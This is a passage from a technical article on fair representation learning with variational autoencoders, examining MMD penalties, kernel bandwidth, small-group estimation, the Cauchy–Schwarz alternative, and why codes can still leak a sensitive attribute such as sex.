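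$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\int\big|\varphi_0(\omega)-\varphi_1(\omega)\big|^2\,\mathcal N(\omega;0,2\gamma I)\,d\omega,\qquad \varphi_s(\omega)=\mathbb E\big[e^{i\omega\cdot z}\mid s\big]$$

The function $\varphi_s$ is the characteristic function of the group's codes, which completely determines their distribution. Every frequency has positive weight, so the integral is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) calls a kernel "characteristic" if different distributions always have different average features. The Gaussian kernel also has a related property, universality, which *Copula-based Kernel Dependency Measures* (2012) defines to mean that functions built from the kernel can come arbitrarily close to any bounded continuous function.

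These results hold for whole distributions, or for samples in the limit of infinite size. They guarantee that the penalty is above zero whenever the groups differ, but it may still be too small to influence training.

### The shortcut with 500 random features

Computing the three averages takes a similarity for every pair of codes in the minibatch. Louizos and colleagues instead drew $D=500$ random cosine waves and compared the groups' averages on those:

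$$\psi(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\!\big(\sqrt{2\gamma}\,zW+b\big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of standard normal numbers with one column per feature, and $b$ holds random phases between 0 and $2\pi$. The product of two such feature lists approximates the Gaussian kernel, and the approximation improves as $D$ grows. (The 2015 paper prints $1/\gamma$ where this formula has $\gamma$, so anyone who plugs one number into both of its formulas gets two different kernels.)

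Louizos and colleagues describe the shortcut as fairly accurate and typically much faster, but a count of operations suggests it did not save much computation in their own experiments. With 100 codes of 50 dimensions, computing all the pairwise distances takes about 0.5 million multiplications, while computing 500 features takes 2.5 million. The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the minibatch size for the shortcut and to its square for the full calculation, so the shortcut needs fewer only when the minibatch is larger than the number of features. The shortcut also loses the guarantee above if the 500 waves stay fixed, since two distributions can agree on 500 averages and differ elsewhere. Drawing new waves for each minibatch restores the guarantee.

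For an $s$ with more than two values, the comparisons with the pooled codes $Z$ add up to

$$\sum_{k}\ell_{\mathrm{MMD}}(Z_{s=k},Z)$$

Comparing each group with the pooled data requires only one comparison per group instead of one per pair of groups. But the pool includes the group itself, so if a group has population share $p$, its squared distance from the pool is only $(1-p)^2$ times its squared distance from everyone else. This factor is 0.01 for a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.81 for one that makes up 10%. Most of the penalty then comes from small groups, whose averages are the noisiest. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) also uses random Fourier features, but to penalise differences in predictions under hypothetical interventions on $s$. It compares each group with the unweighted average of the groups' average features, so a large group does not dominate the reference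 point.

### The same leak at different bandwidths

Suppose one group's codes follow $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the other's $\mathcal N(1,1)$. The difference between two codes from the same group is normal with variance 2, and averaging the kernel over it gives $(1+4\gamma)^{-1/2}$. Across groups the difference also has mean 1, which multiplies the average by $e^{-\gamma/(1+4\gamma)}$. Hence

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+4\gamma}}\Big(1-e^{-\gamma/(1+4\gamma)}\Big).$$

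With groups of equal size, the best possible probe guesses the group from whether the code is above 0.5, and is right 69% of the time. A vendor using the same cut-off would approve 69% of one group and 31% of the other. Changing $\gamma$ changes the penalty but none of these percentages.

| $\gamma$ | Means differ by 1, one dimension | Standard deviations 1 and 2, one dimension | Means differ by 1 in one of 50 dimensions |
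|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 50 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| *Best probe* | *69%* | *66%* | *69%* |

When $\gamma$ is too small, the kernel has nearly the same value for every pair of codes, about $1-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2$. The penalty then reduces to $2\gamma$ times the squared distance between the means, so the method only matches the groups' means and can miss differences in spread. In the middle column, two groups with the same mean and different spreads are almost as easy to tell apart as the shifted groups, but at $\gamma=0.005$ their penalty is 16 times smaller. When $\gamma$ is too large, the kernel is near zero for almost every pair of people, and the averages depend on the rare pairs whose codes happen to be very close.

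The last column is closer to the real models, most of which have 50-dimensional codes. Each of the 49 dimensions that don't differ multiplies the penalty by $(1+4\gamma)^{-1/2}$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the best value in the table for one dimension, the penalty is far below the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks normally use. Such a penalty would stay at zero throughout training even while a simple probe could recover the attribute.

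Raising the weight $\beta$ can make up for a penalty that is uniformly ten times too small, but not for one of $10^{-13}$. It also doesn't change how the kernel weighs a difference in spread against a difference in means. Because the penalty's size and this weighting both depend on the kernel, MMD values from different papers are comparable only if the kernels match. Louizos and colleagues do not report their $\gamma$, which makes their penalty hard to reproduce.

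When the mean of $d$-dimensional, unit-variance codes shifts slightly, the penalty is largest at $\gamma=1/(2d)$. Botros and Tomczak used this setting, which gives 0.01 for their 50-dimensional Adult codes. With it, the penalty more than halved the 2015 model's gap of 5.4 percentage points on Adult and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. A common alternative is the median heuristic, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes as setting the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of observations. For 50 independent unit-variance dimensions, this gives $\gamma\approx0.005$, and $\gamma$ adapts if the codes spread out or contract during training.

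Neither rule is ideal for every kind of difference, since a bandwidth that suits a shift in the whole distribution may be too wide for fine structure. The standard remedy is to add up Gaussian kernels with several values of $\gamma$. The sum is itself a valid kernel, and it responds to any difference that at least one of its parts detects. The values still have to suit the number of dimensions. In the 50-dimensional example, kernels with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=50$ would contribute practically nothing to the sum.

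### Small groups and minibatches

The formula at the start of this section averages over all pairs within a group, including each code paired with itself. These self-pairs have a similarity of 1 whatever the distribution, and they inflate $A$ and $B$ but not $C$. If the groups do not differ at all, the expected value of the penalty is

$$(1-\mu)\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity of two different people's codes. In 50 dimensions with $\gamma=0.01$, $\mu$ is 0.375. The table gives the result for minibatches of 100, along with the random variation in an estimate that leaves the self-pairs out. For comparison, the true squared MMD in the shifted example is 0.007.

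| Group sizes | Expected value with self-pairs, identical groups | Standard deviation without self-pairs, identical groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 67 and 33 (typical for sex in Adult) | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, the self-pairs contribute about ten times as much to the penalty as a real leak that lets a probe reach 69%. This does little harm in a statistical test, because the tester compares the value with what chance alone would produce. But it distorts training, because the self-pairs' contribution shrinks as $\mu$ grows. The optimiser can therefore lower the penalty by squeezing everyone's codes closer together, which discards information without making the groups more alike.

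The unbiased estimate leaves each person's pairing with themselves out of the within-group sums, so *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) divides those sums by $n_0(n_0-1)$ and $n_1(n_1-1)$. The estimate's expected value is the true squared MMD for any group sizes, so errors average out over many minibatches, although single estimates can be negative. It also works with random Fourier features if one subtracts each code's product with itself from the within-group sums.

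The unbiased estimate is still noisy. For 90 and 10 people, its standard deviation is 0.009, which is larger than the 0.007 that training is supposed to detect. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) provides ways to estimate this variance from data, including for groups of unequal size. If a group makes up 3% of the population, about one in five random minibatches of 100 people contains at most one of its members, so the unbiased estimate is undefined.

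Balanced batches help with both problems. The program can draw 50 people from each group for the penalty and compute the other terms of the objective on an ordinary random minibatch, so that the reconstruction and label losses still reflect the real population. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) points out that, in a one-off statistical test, cutting the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one throws away data and makes the test less powerful. This matters little in training, because people left out of one batch appear in later ones. But each member of the smaller group appears more often, and the encoder may learn to equalise the representations of those particular people instead of the group they come from.

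Missing values of $s$ make the shortage worse. When Botros and Tomczak kept $s$ for only 5% of the records, a random minibatch of 100 would have included about five people whose sex was known. They suggest this is one reason MMD did worse there than a penalty based on mutual information.

### Whole groups or groups within each label

The penalty compares all men with all women. A natural alternative compares male high earners with female high earners, and then does the same for everyone else. For a code that is informative about the label, the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds returns here, because each group's distribution is a mixture over labels:

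$$q(z\mid s)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid s)\,q(z\mid s,y)$$

If the parts match, the different weights make the wholes differ. If the wholes match, the parts have to differ to compensate.

In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners. If a predictor ranks people perfectly within each group and gives the top 20% of each a positive prediction, it identifies 20 of every 31 high-earning men, or 65%. It identifies all of the high-earning women and also gives positive predictions to some other women. The demographic parity gap is zero, but the true positive rates differ by 35 points. The predictor therefore violates equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true positive rates.

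Matching within each label would instead push predictions of that one label towards equalized odds, and would leave $s$ partly recoverable from the code. It also needs labels and makes the small-sample problem much worse. A random minibatch of 100 from Adult contains, on average, fewer than four high-income women.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz alternative

MMD remains in use well beyond variational autoencoders. *FnRGNN* (2025), for example, adds a Gaussian-kernel MMD penalty to a neural network that makes numerical predictions about the members of a network such as a social graph. Other recent work tries to replace it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, build a penalty from the same three kernel averages but take their logarithms first:

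$$\ell_{\mathrm{CS}}=\log A+\log B-2\log C$$

MMD is the squared distance between the groups' average features, whereas this penalty depends only on the angle between them. Multiplying all three averages, $A$, $B$ and $C$, by the same number leaves it unchanged. In the shifted example it equals $2\gamma/(1+4\gamma)$ for any number of dimensions, so the 49 matching dimensions no longer hide the leak. That holds for exact averages, but with 100 samples and $\gamma=0.5$, the self-pairs would dominate $A$ and $B$ while $C$ stayed close to zero, so the estimate would be large even for identical groups. Even with the logarithms, the penalty still needs a sensible bandwidth, which Liu and colleagues set with the median heuristic.

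They compared penalties on several datasets and averaged each result over ten runs. The datasets below are Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and ACS-I (a newer income task from US survey data). All gaps are in percentage points.

| Dataset and $s$ | Parity gap: no penalty / MMD / Cauchy–Schwarz | Equal opportunity gap: no penalty / MMD / Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 / 2.5 / 2.4 | 8.4 / 17.5 / 2.3 |
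| Adult, race | 13.5 / 2.6 / 2.2 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 0.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.2 / 3.1 / 1.3 | 11.4 / 3.2 / 0.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.2 / 4.4 / 1.8 | 19.4 / 5.6 / 1.5 |
| ACS-I, sex | 10.3 / 2.5 / 0.8 | 2.1 / 4.9 / 0.9 |
| ACS-I, race | 10.1 / 1.5 / 0.8 | 7.4 / 4.0 / 1.3 |

For sex in Adult and ACS-I, MMD reduced the parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, as expected from the argument about whole groups. In the other four rows, it reduced both gaps. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps in all six rows, and for sex in Adult it also kept accuracy higher than MMD did (83.3% against 81.9%, down from 85.6% without a penalty). The definitions still conflict, though, because with Adult's base rates, a predictor that accurate can have small gaps on both measures only if its false positive rate is higher for women than for men.

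The comparison also gives little evidence about which distance is better for codes. Liu and colleagues applied their penalty to the network's predictions and MMD to its internal representation, so the two runs differ in where the penalty is applied as well as in its formula. A penalty on the predictions for one task gives no protection when a vendor trains a different model on the representation.

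Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They claim a tighter bound than MMD gives, but they set out to prove only that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between two normal distributions never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof uses half of the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence they define, and with the full divergence the inequality can fail. For normal distributions with means 1 and 0 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 1.02 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.82.

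### A one-dimensional fair autoencoder from 2026

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses MMD in the setting where it is easiest to get right, a one-dimensional code. The code is meant to capture a person's underlying ability independently of $s$. The kernel has $\gamma=1$, the minibatches hold 64 people, and the penalty has a weight of 10. With this $\gamma$, the shifted example gives a value of 0.16 in one dimension, compared with about $10^{-18}$ in 50. The penalty acts on the same means that the method later uses, so no sampling noise hides a difference between groups. The decoder doesn't receive $s$, so removing $s$ from the code depends entirely on the MMD penalty.

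The experiments include a predictor that uses only this code, which is a reasonable indirect check for leakage. One task was to predict the first-year grades of Black and white students at US law schools. With codes from an ordinary variational autoencoder, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions (roughly, how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's) was 69% of an unconstrained model's. With the MMD penalty, it was 0.9%, and prediction error rose from 0.3% to 3.8% above the unconstrained model's. On Communities and Crime, a dataset with over 100 features, the distance fell from 35% to 0.1% of the unconstrained model's, and the error rose from 34% to 63% above it.

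The penalty removed most of the group difference that mattered for these two predictions. The experiments did not include a probe trained to recover $s$ from the code, so they don't show how much group difference a vendor predicting another target could still find.

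## Why can a model built for independence still leak?

The generative model behind the variational fair autoencoder draws every person's code $z$ from the same prior, so $z$ and $s$ are independent in that model. But vendors receive codes from the encoder, and its distribution of codes $q(z\mid s)$ can differ between groups whatever the prior is. Moyer and colleagues also assume a prior that doesn't depend on $s$, and call this "a willful model misspecification" because the codes of an arbitrary encoder probably depend on $s$.

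### What the divergence term controls

The ELBO ties the encoder to the prior only through the divergence term. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, split the average of this term over the $N$ training records into two parts:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(n;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The average KL term in a variational autoencoder's training objective has two parts. One is $I(n;z)$, the information a code carries about which record it came from. The other is the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Both have been estimated, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), for ordinary variational autoencoders trained on MNIST.

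| Code dimensions | Average divergence | Information about the record | Distance of all codes from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The larger models' codes, taken together, are far from the prior, but even a perfect match would do little to prevent leakage. Suppose women make up 32.5% of the data, and their codes fill the lowest 32.5% of a standard normal distribution while men's codes fill the rest. The overall distribution equals the prior, yet a cut-off at −0.45 separates the sexes perfectly.

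Reducing the information about the record doesn't equalise the groups either. If the record includes $s$, the chain rule gives

$$I(x;z)=I(z;s)+I(x;z\mid s).$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, use this identity with groups of class labels in place of $s$, and construct encoders with the same total divergence split differently among its parts. In a simple example, records contain two unrelated yes-or-no facts, sex and home ownership, each split evenly. One encoder stores sex as −1 or +1 with some noise, and another stores home ownership in the same way. Their divergence terms are identical, but only the first leaks sex. The divergence caps the leakage because $I(z;s)$ is one of its parts, but a cap of 20 nats does not constrain leakage of a yes-or-no attribute, which holds at most 0.69 nats.

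The table also shows a separate risk to people in the training data. With 60,000 images, codes can carry at most $\log 60{,}000=11.0$ nats of information about which record they came from, and the 20-dimensional codes come within 0.33 nats of that limit. Anyone with the training records and the encoder could therefore usually identify a code's record and look up the person's sex, though a probe can't use this lookup on new people.

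Even ideal training may equalise only part of the distribution. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, solved the conditional model exactly for linear encoders and decoders. In the fair setting, their best encoder first subtracts the part of the record that $s$ predicts, as in the working-hours example, so the groups' mean codes are equal. It can't equalise anything else, so if men's hours vary more than women's, the codes still differ in spread.

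### The label carries the attribute

Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty mainly because a label that correlates with $s$ can let $s$ "leak" into the code. When the code determines the label exactly, some leakage is unavoidable. The label is then a function of $z$, and processing $z$ cannot add information about $s$, so

$$I(z;s)\ge I(y;s).$$

For Adult, with 67.5% men and base rates of 0.310 and 0.113, the overall rate of high income is 0.246. Writing $H$ for uncertainty in bits,

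$$I(y;s)=H(0.246)-\big[0.675\,H(0.310)+0.325\,H(0.113)\big]=0.805-0.768=0.037.$$

This is about 4% of the 0.91 bits needed to specify someone's sex, and no penalty can remove it from a code that still determines the label. Accuracy would not reveal the leak, because men are the majority of both high earners (85%) and everyone else (62%). The best probe given only the label therefore predicts "man" every time and scores 67.5%, the same as with no information. A ranking measure does reveal the leak. Given the labels of a randomly chosen man and woman, a guess at which is which is right 59.9% of the time, if a coin toss decides when the labels are equal.

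Real codes don't determine the label, and this weakens the bound to

$$I(z;s)\ge I(y;s)-H(y\mid z).$$

If the best prediction of the label from the code is wrong for a share $e$ of people, then $H(y\mid z)$ is at least $2e$ bits. On Adult, the bound therefore doesn't imply any leakage once the error rate exceeds 1.8%. The usual classifiers are wrong about 15% of the time, so the label doesn't force today's codes to leak. A code with no leakage could hold up to 0.768 of the label's 0.805 bits.

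In practice, the code leaks $s$ because training rewards it for predicting the label, which is correlated with $s$. A predictor that finds 65% of high earners and wrongly flags 7% of the others, at the same rates for both sexes, would be 86% accurate on Adult. Its predictions alone would carry 0.013 bits of information about sex, so any code that supports this predictor leaks at least that much.

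The two-layer model of 2015 does little to discourage this, because it compares each code with a distribution that depends on the label. Zhang and colleagues analyse a divergence of this kind and show that its average equals

$$I(z;x\mid y)+\mathbb E_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big)$$

when the condition is the label itself. The information $I(z;y)$ doesn't appear. A code can therefore store the label, along with whatever the label reveals about sex, at no cost in this term. Information about sex beyond the label still has a cost, since it is part of $I(z;x\mid y)$. The group penalty has to remove the rest, working against the label loss.

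### When the decoder ignores the attribute

Giving $s$ to the decoder removes the need to store it in the code only if the decoder learns to use $s$, and the ELBO provides little incentive for that. Storing a yes-or-no attribute such as sex in the code adds a penalty of at most 0.69 nats per person to the ELBO. Hoffman and Johnson's 20-dimensional model had an ELBO of −87.45 nats per image, so the penalty for complete leakage would have changed the score by less than 1%. If the decoder makes poor use of $s$, storing sex in the code may improve the reconstruction by more than 0.69 nats, in which case leaking raises the ELBO.

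*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes when a leak is likely. The decoder receives $s$ as a simple on/off signal, but if $s$ is sex, for example, its effect on a photograph of a face depends on hair, age, pose and lighting. If the relationship is too non-linear for such a signal to capture, the code has to carry the variation related to $s$. The paper uses this argument to motivate a different architecture, but the argument also fits the digit experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the code still revealed most digits when only the decoder received $s$.

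A decoder can also ignore $s$ because it is a small input. *Adversarial Information Factorization* (2017) warns that this can happen when the label vector is small relative to a network's other inputs. In the Adult model, the decoder receives 50 numbers from the code and only one or two for sex. If the code already reveals sex early in training, the separate input does not improve the reconstruction, so training does not push the decoder to start using it.

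The same paper suggests a simple check, which is to keep a person's code fixed, switch $s$ and decode again. If "husband" does not become "wife", the code contains most of the information that should have come from $s$. A change shows that the decoder uses $s$, but the code may still contain some information about $s$.

### Codes that are nearly empty

A heavier divergence penalty makes codes noisier, which reduces all the information in them, including information about $s$. Too heavy a penalty causes posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for some or all dimensions equals the prior for every person. A fully collapsed code is pure noise, so it passes every test of independence but is useless for prediction.

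Dang and colleagues derived the exact threshold for their linear model. Let $w$ be the weight on the divergence and $\eta^2$ the variance of the decoder's output noise, both fixed in advance. Remove from the records everything that $s$ predicts linearly, and let $\theta_i$ be the remaining variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the encoder can learn its own noise level, the dimension for that direction collapses when $\theta_i\le w\eta^2$. For normally distributed data, their solution implies that it otherwise holds

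$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\theta_i}{w\eta^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Take three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, and let $\eta^2=0.5$.

| Weight $w$ | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | empty |
| 4 | 0.5 bits | empty | empty |
| 8 | empty | empty | empty |

The penalty first removes the directions that help reconstruction least, regardless of how much they reveal about $s$. If the decoder doesn't use $s$, the variation due to $s$ stays in the $\theta_i$, and a strong proxy for $s$ could be the last direction to disappear. If the decoder uses $s$, a direction that $s$ largely explains has little variance left and collapses early, though that remaining variance may still be useful. For example, if the difference between men and women explains 90% of the variation in a feature, the other 10% describes individuals and may fall below the threshold.

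Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. When Dang and colleagues trained conditional models to fill in the other three quarters of a handwritten digit from its bottom-left quarter, more dimensions collapsed as $w$ or $\eta$ rose. In a separate linear model with five code dimensions and $w=4$, three dimensions collapsed when the encoder could learn its own variance, but none did when the variance was fixed. Dang and colleagues recommend a smaller weight or a fixed variance. In a fair autoencoder, a smaller weight preserves useful information but reduces the noise that hides $s$, so the group penalty has to remove more information about $s$.

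A probe near chance is therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the code still predicts something.

### Why averages reveal more than samples

The noise in a sampled code contains no information about the person, so a sample can't reveal more about $s$ than the encoder's outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together do, and it usually reveals much less.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, saw the effect on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They trained a variational autoencoder with three sensitive attributes, including whether the person was male. They then trained neural networks on its codes to predict heavy makeup, a label the encoder had not seen in training. Networks trained on the means were more accurate than networks trained on samples, but had a "very unfavorable" demographic parity gap.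 The paper doesn't give the size of either difference. Makeup is an extreme case because it correlates so strongly with sex, and some of the extra accuracy may well have come from recovering sex.

They also found that drawing one fixed sample per image made the predictors overfit, so they drew a fresh sample for every training step. This creates a problem for a producer who wants to share codes with vendors. One draw per person hides $s$ best but led to overfitting, while many draws would let a vendor average out the noise.

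Noise also protects less as the number of dimensions grows. In the earlier example, the groups' means differed by 0.2 in a single dimension with a noise level of 1, and the best probe was right 54% of the time. If the same difference occurs in each of 50 dimensions, with independent noise, the distance between the groups' means grows to $0.2\sqrt{50}=1.41$, and the best probe is right 76% of the time from a single draw. A producer who inspects one dimension at a time could easily miss this leak.

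### Networks that cannot remove information

Without noise, removing information is much harder. By the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues introduced earlier, if every layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, then

$$I(z;s)=I(x;s)$$

at every layer. The quickest proof runs in both directions. The code is computed from the record, so it can't contain more information about $s$ than the record does. A one-to-one map is reversible, so one can compute the record from the code, and the record can't contain more information than the code either. Cerrato and colleagues instead show that the entropies of $x$ and $z$, and their joint entropies with $s$, are equal. For continuous data that version needs more care, because merely rescaling a continuous variable changes its entropy.

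The theorem depends on the network really being one-to-one. Cerrato and colleagues say that two different records always get different codes if the activation functions are one-to-one, even when the code has fewer dimensions than the record. That is false in general. Suppose a record has two columns, weekly working hours and a column $m$ that equals 1 for men and 0 for women, and the layer computes

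$$z=\text{hours}-36-6m.$$

A woman who works 40 hours and a man who works 46 both get $z=4$. If the two groups' hours have the same distribution around their averages of 36 and 42, the code contains no information about sex. Applying tanh afterwards doesn't change this, since tanh is one-to-one. The linear step merges records, as can any layer that reduces the number of dimensions.

But the merging requires exact weights. If the weight on $m$ is 5.9 instead of 6 and hours are whole numbers, the women's codes are whole numbers and the men's are not, so the codes reveal everyone's sex. For a finite dataset, nearly every choice of weights gives distinct records different codes, so the theorem describes typical weights well.

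The same example shows why training has trouble finding the exceptions. Mutual information stays at its maximum for almost every weight and drops only at isolated values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cerrato and colleagues note that mutual information is piecewise constant for discrete data. A smoother penalty such as MMD would guide the weight towards 6, but the penalty would already be close to zero at a weight of 5.9.

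Limited precision can also destroy information. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid function returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17, so all records beyond that point get the same output. Rounding the codes to a few bits merges many more records. The ReLU activation function also merges records because it turns every negative number into zero. But none of these operations specifically removes $s$, and even a one-bit code can store sex. Cerrato and colleagues tested a ReLU version of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it did not consistently remove information about $s$.

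The proof doesn't apply to a stochastic encoder because the clouds of codes for different records overlap. One code could have come from many records, so nobody can reverse the map. In the hours example with the slightly wrong weight, suppose the groups are equally large and each group's hours have a standard deviation of 12. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one hour blurs the decimals, and the best probe's accuracy falls from 100% to about 50.2%. Noise makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a probe could still detect a group difference much larger than the noise.

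Cerrato and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Their probes recovered $s$ well above chance from deterministic models at many or all penalty weights, but came close to chance on stochastic or quantised models at high weights. One of the quantised models was deterministic, so coarse codes can apparently prevent most leakage without randomness.

### When the underlying factors are correlated

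Disentanglement is a related goal, in which each dimension of a code represents one underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour. Deleting the dimension that represents sex does not remove all information about sex from the code if sex correlates with the other factors.

In the working-hours example, a code that stores actual hours is disentangled, since it describes only hours, but it leaks information about sex because men work longer on average. A code that stores hours relative to the group average is independent of sex, but it mixes the two factors, and recovering the actual hours requires knowing $s$. So when factors are correlated, a code cannot both represent each factor separately and be independent of $s$.

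*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that the usual training objective favours mixing correlated factors. In the paper's example, the factors are foot length and height. A standard prior treats all code dimensions as independent, so a model with one dimension for each factor would generate many short people with very large feet. Such people are rare in the data, so generating them lowers the model's likelihood. Under mild conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the data perfectly only if its codes mix the correlated factors.

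The study covered 4,260 models trained on image datasets with artificially correlated factors. Its unsupervised part compared six kinds of variational autoencoder. The table gives the entanglement score for each kind on the Shapes3D dataset, where object size and viewing angle were correlated. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the code.

| Correlation | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
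|---|---|---|
| none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The other two datasets showed the same pattern, but the increases were smaller. Typically, one code dimension followed the combined change in both factors and another described deviations from it. When Träuble and colleagues treated one of the correlated factors as sensitive and predicted the other, unfairness also rose as the correlation got stronger.

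A linear regression trained on 100 labelled examples improved the score from 0.38 to 0.17 by replacing the two mixed dimensions with estimates of the true factors. Using 10,000 examples lowered the score only to 0.15. The regression makes the factors easier to separate, but its estimates of two correlated factors still correlate, so deleting one estimate does not remove all the information about that factor.

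Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better, often producing perfect disentanglement and occasionally an unfairness score of zero. Such pairs are easy to get from consecutive video frames of a moving robot arm. They don't exist for sex or race, because nobody can observe the same person with only that attribute changed. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that intervening on sensitive attributes may be impossible.

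Creager and colleagues complained in 2019 that the disentanglement literature offered little guidance on correlated attributes. Later methods relax or drop the independence assumption. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, require independence only between groups of dimensions, so that factors that belong together can share a group. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the requirement and instead trains the model so that recombining parts of different codes produces valid images. On Shapes3D, correlating one to three pairs of factors lowered this method's score on DCI, a standard disentanglement measure, from 0.84 to about 0.80. However, DCI averages over all the factors, and Träuble and colleagues found that such overall scores can hide the entanglement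 of a single pair.

*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) reports that, on a test set with correlated factors, its method ranked among the three best on the same measure, but the separate parts of the code held only some of the information about the factors and were not specific to particular factors. A producer who deleted one of those parts could not be sure that the factor was gone.

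## Can the information about the attribute be penalised directly?

The natural penalty on leakage is the mutual information $I(z;s)$, but nobody can compute it exactly for high-dimensional codes. Moyer and colleagues instead use an upper bound, most of whose terms an autoencoder already computes. The more common alternative is an adversary, a classifier trained to predict $s$ from the code while the encoder is trained to prevent this. An adversary gives only a lower bound on the leakage, so making that bound small does not guarantee that the leakage is small.

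### An upper bound from a decoder

The derivation starts from the chain-rule identity in the previous section, $I(x;z)=I(z;s)+I(x;z\mid s)$. That identity assumed that the record includes $s$, but it also holds for other records if the encoder reads only $x$ and adds noise unrelated to $s$. The code then reveals nothing more about $s$ to someone who already has the record, so $I(z;s\mid x)=0$. Rearranging gives

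$$I(z;s)=I(z;x)-I(z;x\mid s).$$

The leakage is the code's information about the record, minus the part that would still be news to someone who knew $s$. That part equals $H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid z,s)$. The last quantity is the uncertainty about the record that remains given both the code and the attribute, and no decoder's average log-loss can be lower. Putting the decoder's loss in its place gives

$$I(z;s)\;\le\;\underbrace{I(z;x)}_{\text{compression}}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction error}}\;-\;H(x\mid s).$$

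$H(x\mid s)$ depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. The right side exceeds the left by $D$, the mismatch between the decoder's output and the true distribution of records.

As in the 2015 model, storing sex in the code is penalised and brings no benefit if the decoder already has $s$. Suppose records have two unrelated yes-or-no columns, each split evenly, one for home ownership and one that reveals sex exactly. Suppose also that both decoders are otherwise perfect. Then $H(x\mid s)$ is 1 bit, and the other terms, also in bits, are as follows.

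| Code stores | True leakage | Compression | Error if decoder uses $s$ | Bound | Error if decoder ignores $s$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| home ownership | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sex | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bound equals the true leakage in every row when the decoder uses $s$. If the decoder ignores $s$, the bound is still valid, but it is 1 bit whatever the code stores, so it provides no training signal for removing sex.

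### The autoencoder and the predictor

Moyer and colleagues subtract this bound, with weight $\lambda$, from the ELBO of a conditional autoencoder. Training then maximises the average over the data of

$$(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big).$$

The final divergence is the compression term, since its average over people is $I(z;x)$. Combining this with the earlier identity for the ELBO shows what $\lambda$ does. The objective equals

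$$-H(x\mid s)-(1+\lambda)\big[I(z;s)+D\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

so $\lambda$ multiplies the leakage and the decoder's mismatch equally. If storing sex adds 0.3 nats of leakage but lets a mediocre decoder reduce its mismatch by 0.4, the leak pays off at every $\lambda$. A larger weight can still clean the code in practice, but only because the program computes the compression term approximately.

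The approximation is needed because $q(z)$ is a mixture of everybody's clouds, and the divergence from a mixture has no exact formula. Moyer and colleagues use the average divergence between pairs of people in a minibatch of size $b$ instead:

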